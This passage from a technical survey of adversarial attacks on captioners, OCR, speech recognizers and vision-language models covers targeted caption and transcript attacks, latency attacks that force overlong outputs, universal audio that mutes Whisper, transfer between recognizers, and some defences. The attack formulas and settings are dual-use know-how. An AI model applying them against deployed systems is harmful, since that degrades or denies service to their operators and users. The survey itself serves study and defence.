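Show-and-Tell seemed much more resistant. GEM produced the full caption in only 44.0% of attempts, and it succeeded less often on words later in the caption. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which receives the picture's features only at its first step. A change to the picture has to pass through every earlier step to influence a late word.

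But much of this resistance disappeared when Xu and colleagues tested a different copy of the model, the one Chen and colleagues had attacked. On that copy, GEM succeeded 71.3% of the time and Chen and colleagues' margin loss succeeded 65.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues had reported 95.8% for the same loss, but they had searched for a suitable weight for each picture, while Xu and colleagues used a single weight for all pictures. This difference probably explains much of the 30-point gap.

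Xu and colleagues also tried to force unusual sentence structures in a test with two examples. Of the three captioners, only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced a passive sentence, and none produced the relative clause. Such failures would not appear in the main results, because every target there was a caption the attacked model had itself produced.

### Changing a word in an image of text

Text recognition turns a picture of writing into characters. Many recognizers use CTC and treat narrow vertical strips of the image as frames, much as DeepSpeech does with short segments of audio. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source recognizer with a beam-search decoder. They minimized the CTC loss plus the squared size of the perturbation.

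Song and Shmatikov tried to make Tesseract read a word as its opposite, such as "hire" as "fire" or "overtly" as "covertly". For 120 pairs of words in 16 fonts and styles, the output matched the target in 79% to 97% of cases, averaging about 93%. The average L2 perturbation was between 1.4 and 1.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. They break the results down by font, not by word length. They allowed more letter changes in longer words, from two in words of up to five letters to four in words of ten or more, so a breakdown by length would not separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of changes allowed.

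Attacking a text recognizer is arguably harder than attacking a classifier because the output must match the target in length and in every character. A perturbation that works on one word may also fail on another, because the recurrent network's output depends on the surrounding letters. For example, a perturbation that makes Tesseract read the "in" of "include" as "ex" may not do the same to "internally".

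Tesseract can reject an image as too noisy, whereas an ordinary classifier always returns a label. This was a serious problem for attacks on printed pages, because these attacks need larger changes to survive printing and scanning. Song and Shmatikov give one successful example, in which Tesseract read "superiority" as "inferiority", but it needed about five times the usual distortion.

Tesseract's output was also passed to classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. On perturbed images of 250 reviews from the film site IMDB, Tesseract produced the attacker's intended text 88.7% of the time, yet the classifier mislabelled all 250 reviews. An attacker who needs only a wrong label can therefore tolerate some mistakes in the text.

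### The same attack on a label and a word

Yuan and colleagues used their version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on a CTC text recognizer and on the Inception-v3 classifier. For the recognizer, the target was a common word with the same number of letters as the original. The table shows the results with five attempts at finding the weight.

| Model and images | Success | L2 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
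| Classifier, ImageNet | 100% | 0.34 | 343 |
| Text recognizer, SVT | 100% | 0.58 | 1,616 |
| Text recognizer, ICDAR 2013 | 100% | 0.82 | 1,706 |
| Text recognizer, IIIT5K | 100% | 1.96 ÷ 2 = 0.98 | 5,055 |

Attacks on the words needed 1.7 to 2.8 times as much distortion as attacks on the labels, and at least 4.7 times as many steps. Some of this difference may be due to the type of output, but the networks and images also differ. Text recognizers of this type usually receive about 3,200 grey pixels, while Inception-v3 receives about 268,000 values, so an attacker has far fewer values to adjust when attacking a text recognizer.

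Yuan and colleagues' method adjusts the weights of the two losses during the search instead of trying several fixed values. It took 253 steps to attack the classifier and 480 to 682 to attack the recognizer, which narrowed the gap in speed to a factor of 1.9 to 2.7 but did not reduce the gap in distortion.

Unlike a label, a word can gain or lose characters. Yuan and colleagues tested edits to rows of handwritten digits, for example changing "24500" to "294500" (insertion), "29500" (substitution) or "2400" (deletion). They also inserted a repeated digit, as in "245500", for which CTC needs a blank between the two fives. In most cases, the alignment changed only around the edited digit and settled within 100 steps, and the remaining steps reduced the perturbation. This suggests that the effect of a small edit can stay local even when the network scores the whole row together.

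Later work covered recognizers without CTC. In *What Machines See Is Not What They Get* (2020), Xu, Chen and colleagues attacked three CTC recognizers and two that use attention to write one character at a time. They report large drops in performance for all five. In one example, an attention recognizer read "veer" as "ieee".

### Captioning models in 2025 and 2026

Newer captioners use transformers but remain vulnerable to attackers who know the model. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) describes universal perturbations that change 7 of an image's 577 patches, or about 1.2% of its area, though a small area can still be conspicuous. These perturbations produced the attacker's chosen captions, including offensive ones, in 94% to 96% of cases.

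Many current systems, such as LLaVA, connect an image encoder to a large language model that can answer questions as well as write captions. LLaVA's standard version uses the CLIP encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that white-box attacks aimed at producing chosen captions fully compromised this version. The attacks took 10,000 steps and changed each pixel by at most 4 or 8 of 255 brightness levels. Models with AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder trained to resist attacks, largely withstood them and still captioned normal pictures well. FARE, another robust encoder, failed at the limit of 8. The choice of encoder therefore made a large difference, even though all these models write free text.

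An attacker may be able to control a system's description of an image without using its language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a targeted attack that uses only the image encoder. It changes a picture of a tank until the encoder's output resembles a chosen target, and the system then describes an ambulance. The attack on Qwen2-Audio's encoder works similarly. Matching the encoder's output gives the decoder much more of the information it needs than changing a classifier's label does, which may be why Chen and colleagues' classifier attacks rarely carried over to captions.

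Attacks on the encoder can also cause different kinds of errors from attacks on the output words. In three examples from *VEAttack* (2025), an untargeted attack on the output words left parts of the original caption in place, such as "running" or "in the water". An attack on the encoder alone produced captions that mentioned unrelated objects, including a bear and a game controller.

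## Attacks on the length of the output

An attacker can also change the length of the output without choosing its words. The attacker may try to make the model write nothing, or to keep it writing for as long as possible. Neither goal has a direct counterpart in attacks on a fixed-label classifier, which always returns exactly one label.

### One token decides when to stop

An autoregressive decoder runs once for every token it writes. It stops when it writes the end token or reaches the program's token limit. The end token therefore determines both where the text ends and how much computing it takes. Suppose a speech recognizer needs 100 milliseconds to process the audio and another 10 milliseconds for each token. A transcript of 20 tokens takes 0.3 seconds, and one that runs to a limit of 1,000 tokens takes 10.1 seconds.

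A CTC recognizer scores every frame of the audio regardless of the text it outputs, so a longer transcript doesn't make the network run for longer. An attacker can still make it output an empty transcript, as Carlini and Wagner did with DeepSpeech.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "latency attack" for any attack that makes a model run slower or use more resources. It classifies these as attacks on availability, and attacks that change the output as attacks on integrity. A latency attack can leave the output unchanged, but latency attacks on decoders usually lengthen the text, which changes the output too.

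Latency attacks also exist for some classifiers. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists several against image classifiers that skip their later layers when an earlier one gives a high-confidence prediction. The attacker alters the image so that the classifier uses all its layers. This raises the computation to roughly that of the full network, whereas a decoder's computation grows with every extra token until the output reaches the length cap.

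### Making Whisper write nothing

In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues made short pieces of audio that stop Whisper from transcribing whatever speech follows. Each piece lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 audio samples, and probably sounds like static. It is universal, so the attacker can prepare it in advance and play it before any recording by any speaker. If a is this piece of audio and $a\oplus x^{(j)}$ is recording j with the piece in front, the attacker solves

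$$\max_{a}\;\prod_{j}\Pr\big(\text{end}\mid a\oplus x^{(j)}\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad\|a\|_\infty\le 0.02$$

The limit of 0.02 keeps the piece of audio quieter than typical speech. Training used 2,864 LibriSpeech clips (5.3 hours), and testing used 2,939 other LibriSpeech clips. Each Whisper model needed its own piece of audio.

| Model | Muted, English-only | Muted, multilingual | Training time on one graphics card |
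|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.7% | 99.6% | 0.45 hours |
| Base | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.92 hours |
| Small | 98.6% | 98.7% | 2.6 hours |
| Medium | 99.5% | 97.8% | 8.4 hours |

Random audio of the same kind had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the multilingual medium model, the clips it failed to mute had transcripts averaging 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for the clips it muted. The attack still cut the longer transcripts to an average of 25 words, mainly by removing words rather than changing them.

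The formula for silencing Whisper contains only one token, the end token. To produce a chosen sentence, an attacker must make every word outscore its alternatives, but an empty transcript only requires the end token to outscore every other token at the first step. The attack is therefore the same as a universal targeted attack on a classifier whose labels are Whisper's vocabulary. Silencing DeepSpeech is harder in this respect, because a blank or a space must score highest in every frame.

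Carlini and Wagner silenced DeepSpeech in 2018, and Lu and colleagues used the empty text as a universal target in 2021, although Raina and colleagues later described muting as a new goal. The new part of their work is how little audio the attack needs, since Lu and colleagues' perturbations lasted four seconds.

### Other recordings and other languages

The same pieces of audio also worked on TED talks, British television programmes and short clips read by volunteers, with a lowest success rate of 92.4%. Results were much less consistent in Whisper's translation mode. The table shows how often the multilingual models returned nothing when set to translate foreign speech into English.

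| Model | French | German | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| Base | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Small | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| Medium | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

According to Raina and colleagues, the attack works less well on larger models and on languages further from English. The base model fits the language trend, but the small model was muted most often on Korean, and the medium model was muted almost five times as often on German as on French. The attacker had also trained the audio on English speech in transcription mode, while this experiment used other languages and a different task, so the lower success rates could come from either change or both. Testing the same audio on foreign speech in transcription mode would separate the two effects.

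### Switching the task

The attack by Raina and Gales that makes Whisper translate instead of transcribe can't succeed by making a single token likely, because it has to make a whole English translation likely.

It also needed much more sound than muting did. The weakest version had the same length and volume limit as the muting audio and worked on about 43% of French recordings. Raising the volume limit tenfold increased this to 62%. The version that reached 98% had an amplitude limit of 2.0. Whisper's standard software scales audio to values between −1 and 1, so a limit of 2.0 is no real restriction, and an ordinary audio file couldn't store samples that loud. The 98% success rate was therefore achieved with almost unlimited volume, whereas the muting attack was much quieter.

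For French, the BLEU score under the strong attack was about the same as in normal translation mode (17.5 and 17.4). For German, it fell from 18.9 to 13.0.

### Keeping the end token from winning

To make the output longer, the attacker has to keep the end token from winning at every step. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, use a margin loss for this. If $o_t[z]$ is the score of token z at step t, the attacker minimizes

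$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}\max\Big(o_t[\text{end}]-\max_{z\ne\text{end}}o_t[z],\;-\epsilon\Big)$$

This loss has the same form as the Seq2Sick loss for changing every position, except that the token to avoid is always the end token. A longer text adds more conditions, but each is much weaker than requiring a particular word, because any token except the end token satisfies it.

Wang and colleagues tested length attacks on a German-to-English translation model, using 100 sentences whose normal translations had at most 75 tokens. Even random changes to the source, with 30% of the tokens replaced, made 79 of a million translations exceed 100 tokens. The longest translation they found by random search had 312 tokens, from a source sentence of six.

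The gradient-based search worked best when it could replace every token. In one example, it turned a sentence about handing over a weapon into a string beginning "Die namen name descri", and the model wrote "names" over and over. The change to the input is no longer subtle, but it shows how the decoder fails. After enough repetitions, the preceding text makes another repetition likely, so the model gets stuck in a loop.

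Discrete input was again the main obstacle. When the attacker could set the embeddings to any values instead of choosing real tokens, every attack produced an output of more than 500 tokens.

Attacks rarely made the image captioner Show-and-Tell produce long captions. Even when Wang and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to a quarter of its full range, only one of 500 images led to a caption of more than 20 words, and that caption had 25. They attribute this to the model's strong bias towards the short captions in its training data, and to parts of its decoder that barely respond to changes in their input.

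### Proving that the output stays short

A failed search doesn't show that no long caption exists. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried to prove that a model must stop within K steps for every picture in an allowed range. They ask a solver for the exact value of

$$\max_{x}\;\min_{1\le t\le K}\Big(\max_{z\ne\text{end}}o_t[z]-o_t[\text{end}]\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the lead of the highest-scoring other token over the end token. The minimum is the smallest lead at any step, which matters because the decoder stops as soon as the end token has the highest score. If the leads at three steps are 3.1, 1.2 and −0.4, the decoder stops at the third step. If the overall maximum is negative, every allowed picture has some step at which the end token has the highest score, so no allowed picture can make the output longer than K. If the maximum is positive, the picture that attains it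 makes the output longer than K.

To solve the problem exactly, Wang and colleagues write the whole network as linear constraints with binary variables, one for each unit that can be on or off and one for each token the decoder could choose at each step. Verification methods for classifiers already handled the network itself. The new constraints represent the decoder's choice of token, which becomes the input to the next step.

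The method takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues applied it only to a small model that reads one to three handwritten digits, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. They proved that small perturbations couldn't make the output longer than the correct answer, but for larger ones the method often ran out of time without a result. It also assumes greedy decoding. They didn't apply it to Show-and-Tell, so the reason for that model's resistance is still unknown.

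### Slower captions

*NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) later made other captioners write much longer texts. Its white-box attack lowers the end token's score relative to the other tokens, and also lowers the scores of the words the model currently writes. Changing those words helps because each word depends on the ones before it. After "a woman brushing her teeth in a bathroom", the end token is the natural next choice, so it is easier to avoid once the earlier words have changed.

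NICGSlowDown attacked four image captioners whose output was capped at 60 tokens. In the strongest result, the number of decoder steps rose by 483.86%, to almost six times the normal number. The paper's abstract describes this figure as latency, but the measured time rose by only 199% on a CPU and 290% on a GPU. Time probably grows more slowly than the number of steps because the model processes the image only once, however long the caption is.

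The 483.86% figure probably reflects the 60-token cap more than the strength of the attack. Chen, Song and colleagues got the same figure when they made one of the attack's settings ten times smaller or ten times larger, as one would expect if every caption had already reached the cap. If so, the normal captions averaged about ten tokens, and a higher cap would have given a larger percentage.

Unlike Show-and-Tell, these captioners use attention, so the picture can influence every step. This may be one reason Wang and colleagues had so little success with Show-and-Tell, but we can't confirm this from the comparison because the losses and training data also differ.

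The long captions were also useless. On the captioner with the strongest result, BLEU fell from 0.17 to 0.00, so anyone who read the output would notice the attack. Ordinary attacks, which aim to produce wrong captions, made the output much longer in some cases and slightly shorter in others.

### Slower transcripts and translations

*SlothSpeech* (Haque, Shah and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to three speech recognizers, again with white-box access. Its loss lowers the end token's score at every step and, according to the paper, raises the score of the second most likely token at the last step, where the model would normally stop. The printed formula adds the two terms, so minimizing it would lower the second token's score too. The formula probably has a sign error. The table gives the averages for LibriSpeech with a limit on the largest change to any audio sample.

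| Recognizer | Tokens before | Tokens after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech2Text | 22.2 | 1,001 | 0.22 s | 8.75 s |
| Speech2Text2 | 24.4 | 429.6 | 0.57 s | 10.73 s |
| Whisper | 23.0 | 42.6 | 0.38 s | 0.63 s |

The headline figure of 40 times the normal latency comes from Speech2Text, which reached the cap of 1,001 tokens on every LibriSpeech recording. Whisper took only about two-thirds longer than normal. Haque and colleagues used 100 steps and the same loss weight for all three models, so a search tuned to Whisper might slow it more.

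Speech2Text also sometimes failed to stop without an attack. On another collection, OpenSLR, the transcript of at least one unaltered recording reached the length cap, and the average transcript had 91 tokens, compared with about 22 for the other collections. Part of the vulnerability is therefore an existing defect that the attack triggers much more often.

*NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) examines 1,455 publicly available translation systems and presents a white-box attack that increases the number of decoder steps. An attacker may not need white-box access. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe an earlier attack that made Microsoft's Azure translator take 6,000 times as long to respond. This slowdown can't be compared directly with the others, because a commercial service's response time depends on more than its decoder.

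### Caps and checks

The simplest defence is a lower cap on output length. Speech2Text's longest transcript of an unaltered LibriSpeech recording had 85 tokens, so a cap of 100 would have left every such transcript complete and limited the attack to about 4.5 times the normal number of tokens, instead of 45.

A cap this close to normal use will cut off some legitimate outputs elsewhere. Image captions, for example, vary widely in length. Chen, Song and colleagues found one picture with a two-word caption and another with a 37-word caption, and two people's captions for the same picture had 2 and 16 words. Developers therefore tend to set the cap above the longest caption in the training data. For speech, a program could tie the cap to the length of the recording, since there is a limit to how fast people can talk. This cap would still be stricter for fast speakers and for languages whose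 words the model splits into many tokens.

The cap also has to stop the decoder itself. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a compute-heavy stage from limits on the results that leave it. If a program lets the decoder write 1,001 tokens and then deletes all but the first 100, the user sees a short transcript, but the server has still generated all 1,001. Gu and colleagues also warn that limits on work can make a system less useful and less fair, and they don't consider such limits a complete solution.

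Limits on the number or size of requests don't help much, because one ordinary-looking recording is enough for an attack. A program could stop when the text starts to repeat, which would catch outputs such as "names names names" but might also cut off a song's chorus. It could also check the input for signs of an attack before decoding, but every user would have to wait for the check, and false alarms would block some legitimate recordings. If the check transcribes part of the recording separately, like the one by Yang and colleagues, the attacker might slow down that transcription as well.

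None of these limits prevents muting, which makes the output shorter. But a program should be able to catch many completely muted recordings by flagging any that contain speech but have an empty transcript. Whisper's software can detect whether a recording contains speech, and it never reported "no speech" for the muted recordings. This check wouldn't catch transcripts that the attack only shortens, and an attacker who knew about it could try to produce a short harmless phrase instead of an empty transcript.

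Raina and colleagues suggest transcribing each recording with several models to detect the attack. In their tests, audio made for one size of Whisper never muted another size, so a second model would have exposed it. But this at least doubles the computation for every recording, and an attacker can train the audio on several models at once. One clip trained on three English-only models muted two of them almost every time.

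### Latency research in 2025 and 2026

Most research still assumes an attacker with full access to the model. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list *NICGSlowDown*, *NMTSloth* and *SlothSpeech* as white-box attacks. A later attack that uses images to make vision-language models write long answers also starts with white-box access but can transfer to other models. One of the few black-box attacks on the list comes from the study that slowed Azure's translator.

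Attackers can also interfere during training. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) describes an earlier attack that adds harmful examples to a language model's training data to make the end token less likely. The paper presents its own attack on speech language models, and argues that earlier attacks on audio models used losses too simple to work well.

Gu and colleagues extend this work to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models normally produce long outputs, so a low cap on output length would also stop them from solving difficult problems. One reported prompt looked harmless but led to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

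Slowing a model down doesn't necessarily make the system fail. A user dictating a message may not notice Whisper taking 0.63 seconds instead of 0.38, whereas a driver giving a car a spoken instruction can't wait nine seconds. On a shared server, the slowdown can also delay other users' requests. If one request in 40 takes 40 times as long as normal, the total work almost doubles. With Whisper's smaller slowdown, the same share of adversarial requests would add less than 2%.

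## Transfer between speech recognizers

An attacker who can't see a recognizer's parameters, and doesn't want to send it thousands of queries, can develop the attack on another recognizer, called the proxy, and transfer it to the target. This requires no queries to the target. Cisse and colleagues used transfer in their untargeted trial on Google Voice, and Wallace and colleagues used it against commercial translators.

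Transfer is common between image classifiers, although the rate varies. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) trained several copies of a small classifier of handwritten digits. Every adversarial image that made one copy return a chosen wrong digit made the other copies return it too. On CIFAR-10, Olivier and colleagues measured a targeted transfer rate above 30% between two networks of different depth, compared with 10% for guessing.

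### Targeted attacks on copies of DeepSpeech

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, found that targeted attacks did not transfer even between copies of the same speech recognizer. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech that differed only in the random seed, and picked 98 clips that all nine transcribed correctly. They then used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make one copy transcribe the clips as one of 11 target phrases, such as "open the door". This gave 17,243 adversarial recordings, including some with deliberately loud perturbations, which the attacked copy transcribed as the target with high confidence. None produced the target phrase on another copy, even among its ten most likely transcripts.

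Using the same seed for every copy made no difference. Training on graphics cards introduces small random variations, so two runs with identical settings still produce different networks. Another attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), produced about 240,000 more recordings, and none transferred.

These totals overstate the evidence because the researchers saved many versions of the same attack. The 98 clips and 11 phrases make only 1,078 different combinations. But no successes in 1,078 is still very different from the 100% success rate for handwritten digits.

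Some attacks did transfer when the target was close to the original. The researchers used the recognizer's second most likely transcript of a clip as the target, so an attack might turn "Mary had a little lamb" into "Mary belittled a lamb". Of these attacks, 6.5% transferred with a quiet perturbation and 40% with a loud one. For the third most likely transcript, the rates were 3% and 31%. The louder examples were further from the point where the proxy's output changes, so a slightly different network was more likely to give the same output.

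*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) also reports only limited transfer, in this case between DeepSpeech and a transformer recognizer.

### A disagreement about the cause

Another survey, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), argues instead that the attacks may have failed because the DeepSpeech examples were fitted too closely to one network. It adds that a perturbation's robustness may matter more than the similarity of the two models. Its attack therefore used a noise model to make the perturbations more robust.

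The survey notes that CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in songs, also used random noise for this purpose. Its recordings transferred from the open-source recognizer Kaldi to the commercial service iFlytek, but not to DeepSpeech. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues suspect that iFlytek was using a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model, which would mean the two networks were closely related.

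Both surveys could be right. The attacks on DeepSpeech included high-confidence examples, but a network's output can have high confidence and still change when someone adds a little noise to the recording. The second survey's own transfer tests covered DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts and five from Microsoft's speech service, so a command found among them may not have been the recognizer's first choice.

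### Changing one part of a small recognizer

To find out what prevents targeted transfer, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues changed one part of a recognizer at a time. They first tried this on DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they built a recognizer with about 250,000 parameters that transcribes a single spoken digit from one to nine, character by character.

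The researchers trained five copies of a speech recognizer with identical settings, attacked each one and tested the resulting recordings on the other four. They kept only recordings that the attacked copy transcribed as the target with a confidence above 0.99, and set no special limit on the perturbation. After each change, they trained five new copies.

| Change to the recognizer | Targeted transfer |
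|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| One label for the whole clip instead of characters | 99% |
| Recurrent layer replaced by a convolutional one | 88% |
| Fixed audio preprocessing replaced by trained layers | 60% |
| Images of digits instead of speech | 19% |
| 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits in a row instead of one | 4% |

Changing the output from characters to a single label raised the rate from 42% to 99%. The recordings and the nine possible targets stayed the same, so the number of targets can't explain the difference. This makes it one of the best-controlled comparisons between a sequence output and a fixed label. With character output, the second network has to produce the right symbols in enough frames to spell the word. A few wrong frames can spoil the result, whereas a single label requires only one correct prediction.

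The four-digit result fits the same explanation. If each digit transfers independently with probability 0.42, all four transfer with probability 0.42⁴, or about 3%, which is close to the measured 4%.

But length alone can't explain the failures with DeepSpeech. If each word had transferred 42% of the time, "open the door" would have transferred about 7% of the time, but it never did. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of real recognizers and the variety of their training data. When they trained larger recognizers without recurrent layers on LibriSpeech, nothing transferred either. The table therefore shows which parts matter in a very small recognizer, but not how much each contributes in a real one.

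The researchers flattened each picture into a single row of pixels to fit the audio pipeline, and flattening separates neighbouring pixels. An ordinary image classifier doesn't flatten pictures this way, and the researchers' ordinary classifier had a rate of 100%. The drop for images therefore doesn't show that images are harder to transfer in general.

They also point out that targeted attacks do transfer between systems that recognize speakers. Most of these systems take the same kind of audio as a speech recognizer but return a fixed label.

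### Recognizers pretrained on unlabelled speech

Olivier and colleagues showed that attacks that make a recognizer output a chosen sentence can transfer between much larger recognizers if both had self-supervised pretraining. In this pretraining, the network learns from untranscribed speech by predicting hidden parts of a recording from the rest. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller amount of transcribed speech, usually with the CTC loss. Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Data2Vec are all trained this way. Olivier and Raj, in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022), had already found signs that Wav2Vec2 was vulnerable to transferred attacks, but they had tested only two models.

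The new attack lowers the CTC loss of the target sentence on two proxy models at once, the large versions of Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. A perturbation that works on both is less likely to depend on features specific to one network. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) still attribute the poor transfer of most audio attacks to the use of a single model.

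The search runs for 10,000 steps and returns the perturbation with the lowest target loss on a third model, the base version of Data2Vec, much as developers use held-out data to decide when to stop training. The attack also uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the proxies at each step. In an example that the researchers plotted, removing dropout made the attack work faster on the proxy but much less effectively on other models.

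Olivier and colleagues made 85 adversarial recordings from LibriSpeech clips of three to seven seconds, with an average SNR of 30 dB. The targets were 13 other LibriSpeech sentences, matched to the clips by length. If t is the target sentence, they define targeted success as

$$\max\big(1-\mathrm{WER}(f(x+\delta),\,t),\;0\big)$$

Targeted success gives credit for each correct word. If the output has six words of a ten-word target right and four wrong, the success is 60%, although the attack fails under exact-match scoring. Untargeted success is the word error rate against the correct transcript, capped at 100%. The table covers the 12 recognizers that were not used in the attack.

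| Self-supervised pretraining | Recognizers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| On LibriSpeech or Libri-Light | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| On other or additional collections | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| None | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The proxies, too, learned from LibriSpeech and Libri-Light. WavLM, one of the two recognizers in the middle row, also had Libri-Light in its pretraining data, so a difference in data may not be the only reason for its lower rate.

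The 6–8% in the last row is probably due to chance overlap between English sentences. With a louder perturbation, at 22 dB, this figure fell to 1–4%, while the success rate rose on most of the pretrained recognizers.

Part of the success in the first row came from the decoder. Where possible, Olivier and colleagues ran the recognizers with a language model that favours common word sequences. Without the language model, the six rates fell to between 40% and 64%. The targets were ordinary English sentences, so it corrected small mistakes in the attacker's text just as it would in a normal transcript.

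### Is the pretraining the cause?

Olivier and colleagues then compared versions of Wav2Vec2 with and without pretraining. They used one proxy at a time and 1,000 steps, and measured success by characters instead of words. In the paper's results table, the columns are the proxies and the rows are the attacked models. The caption reverses them, contradicting the column headings and the text.

The table below uses the same layout. All five models were fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech, and the hours in the table are for pretraining.

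| Attacked model | Proxy: base, 960 h | Proxy: large, 960 h | Proxy: large, 60,000 h | Proxy: base, none | Proxy: large, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 960 h | (96%) | 47% | 45% | 3% | 3% |
| Large, 960 h | 45% | (67%) | 37% | 2% | 3% |
| Large, 60,000 h | 29% | 25% | (97%) | 3% | 2% |
| Base, none | 8% | 11% | 7% | (100%) | 19% |
| Large, none | 8% | 11% | 8% | 23% | (100%) |

Figures in brackets are for attacks on the proxy itself. Two unrelated sentences have a character error rate of about 80–85%, so a success rate below about 20% is no better than chance. By that standard, attacks transferred between all the pretrained models, but not between pretrained models and the two models without pretraining. Transfer between those two was close to chance.

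The models without pretraining were also less accurate, with word error rates of 9.1% and 11.3%, against 2–3% for the pretrained ones. To check whether this mattered, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained base model on only 10 hours of transcribed speech, and its word error rate was 11.1%. Attacks made on the large pretrained models still reached about 43% on it. Low accuracy therefore doesn't protect the attacked model, which supports pretraining as the cause.

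The evidence about pretraining is weaker for the proxy. When the same 10-hour model was the proxy, attacks on the two large pretrained models reached only 13% and 6%. Pretraining alone doesn't make a good proxy, and low accuracy may explain some of the poor results for proxies that weren't pretrained.

Combining proxies also helped. With Wav2Vec2 as the only proxy, 9% of the target words appeared in the output of the base Wav2Vec2 model, and with HuBERT alone, 19% did. The full attack, which combined proxies, reached 44% without a language model, but it also used more steps and a different selection of clips.

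Olivier and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining makes different networks learn more of the same features, but they don't measure the overlap. Speech is highly redundant, so a recognizer trained only to transcribe it can rely on a subset of the features in speech, and that subset may differ from one network to the next. A network pretrained to predict hidden parts of a recording needs many more of those features.

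### Does a precise target transfer less well?

Their second hypothesis is that attacks with more precise targets transfer less well. The target of an ordinary image attack is one of ten labels, while the target of a speech attack is one of an enormous number of sentences. A more precise target requires the attacker to use more features, and the second network has to share more of those features for the attack to transfer. The researchers tested this with a very precise target on images and a loose one on speech.

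The image test is the one from the first section, in which the attacker chooses the order of the top k labels. The perturbations were made on ResNet18, a CIFAR-10 classifier, and tried on the deeper ResNet50. For each of 256 images, the program chose k labels at random and gave them random target probabilities that add up to one. PGD then brought the classifier's probabilities closer to these. The researchers repeated the test three times for every k from 1 to 10. They measured success as the share of the k positions with the right label:

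$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{label at rank } i=\text{target at rank } i\big]$$

A random ordering gets each position right 10% of the time for every k. The transfer rate fell nearly to that level as k grew, although the attack kept working on ResNet18. The perturbation limit is 0.03 per pixel value in the main text but an L2 norm of 0.5 in the appendix.

The classifiers and images stayed the same throughout, but the attack's length and confidence changed along with k. The attack used 1,000 steps for each label in the ordering, so with ten labels it ran ten times as long as with one and had more opportunity to overfit to the proxy. With k = 1, the target probability is 1, so the search keeps increasing the label's lead. With three labels at 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17, the first label's score should lead the second's by only about 0.7, and a small difference between the networks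 could reverse the order. On DeepSpeech, higher confidence had raised the transfer rate from 6.5% to 40% for targets of the same kind. The fall in the image test could therefore come from smaller leads instead of a more precise target.

For the loose speech target, the researchers trained five small Conformer recognizers on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, with the CTC loss and different random seeds. The attacker's target was the correct transcript with "But" in front, and the SNR was at least 30 dB. They used 93 clips that didn't already start with "But". An attack counted as a success if the output began with "But", regardless of what followed.

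The attack succeeded 96–100% of the time on the proxies. It transferred 18% of the time on average across the 20 pairs of different models, with rates from 11% to 28%. Olivier and colleagues compare these transfer rates with the 0% for full sentences on DeepSpeech.

That comparison changes the recognizer as well as the target, and the paper doesn't try full-sentence targets on the five Conformers. The attack with the "But" target minimizes the loss of one complete transcript, so the target is as specific as any other sentence. It is easier to reach because most of the transcript stays the same and the success test ignores every word after the first. Targets close to the original transcript also transferred between copies of DeepSpeech, even though those attacks had to produce the whole text.

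Neither test separates target precision from these other causes. A better test would use the same five recognizers and replace one, two, four or all of the words in each transcript, with the same number of steps and the same lead for every target symbol. The results with one and four digits come closer to such a test, but they also involve newly trained recognizers.

Precision can't be the whole explanation. The targets for the pretrained recognizers were complete sentences, and at least half of the target words transferred to six of those recognizers. Given the same recordings and targets, recognizers without pretraining output almost none of the target words.

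### Untargeted transfer in 2026

Making another recognizer produce a wrong transcript is much easier than making it produce a chosen one. On the four recognizers without pretraining, the adversarial recordings that produced at most 8% of the target words still had a WER of 63–91% against the correct transcript. The experiment with copies of DeepSpeech counted only chosen phrases, so its failures don't mean that those recordings were harmless. The 2026 results below are all for untargeted attacks.

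Transfer is especially strong between a public model and its fine-tuned versions. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) made perturbations on public models, including two versions of Whisper and one of Wav2Vec2, and tested them on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, at an SNR of at least 27 dB and without any queries to the fine-tuned models. Transfer persisted after fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech. This fits the suspicion that CommanderSong worked on iFlytek because iFlytek's recognizer shared an origin with the model used to make the attack.

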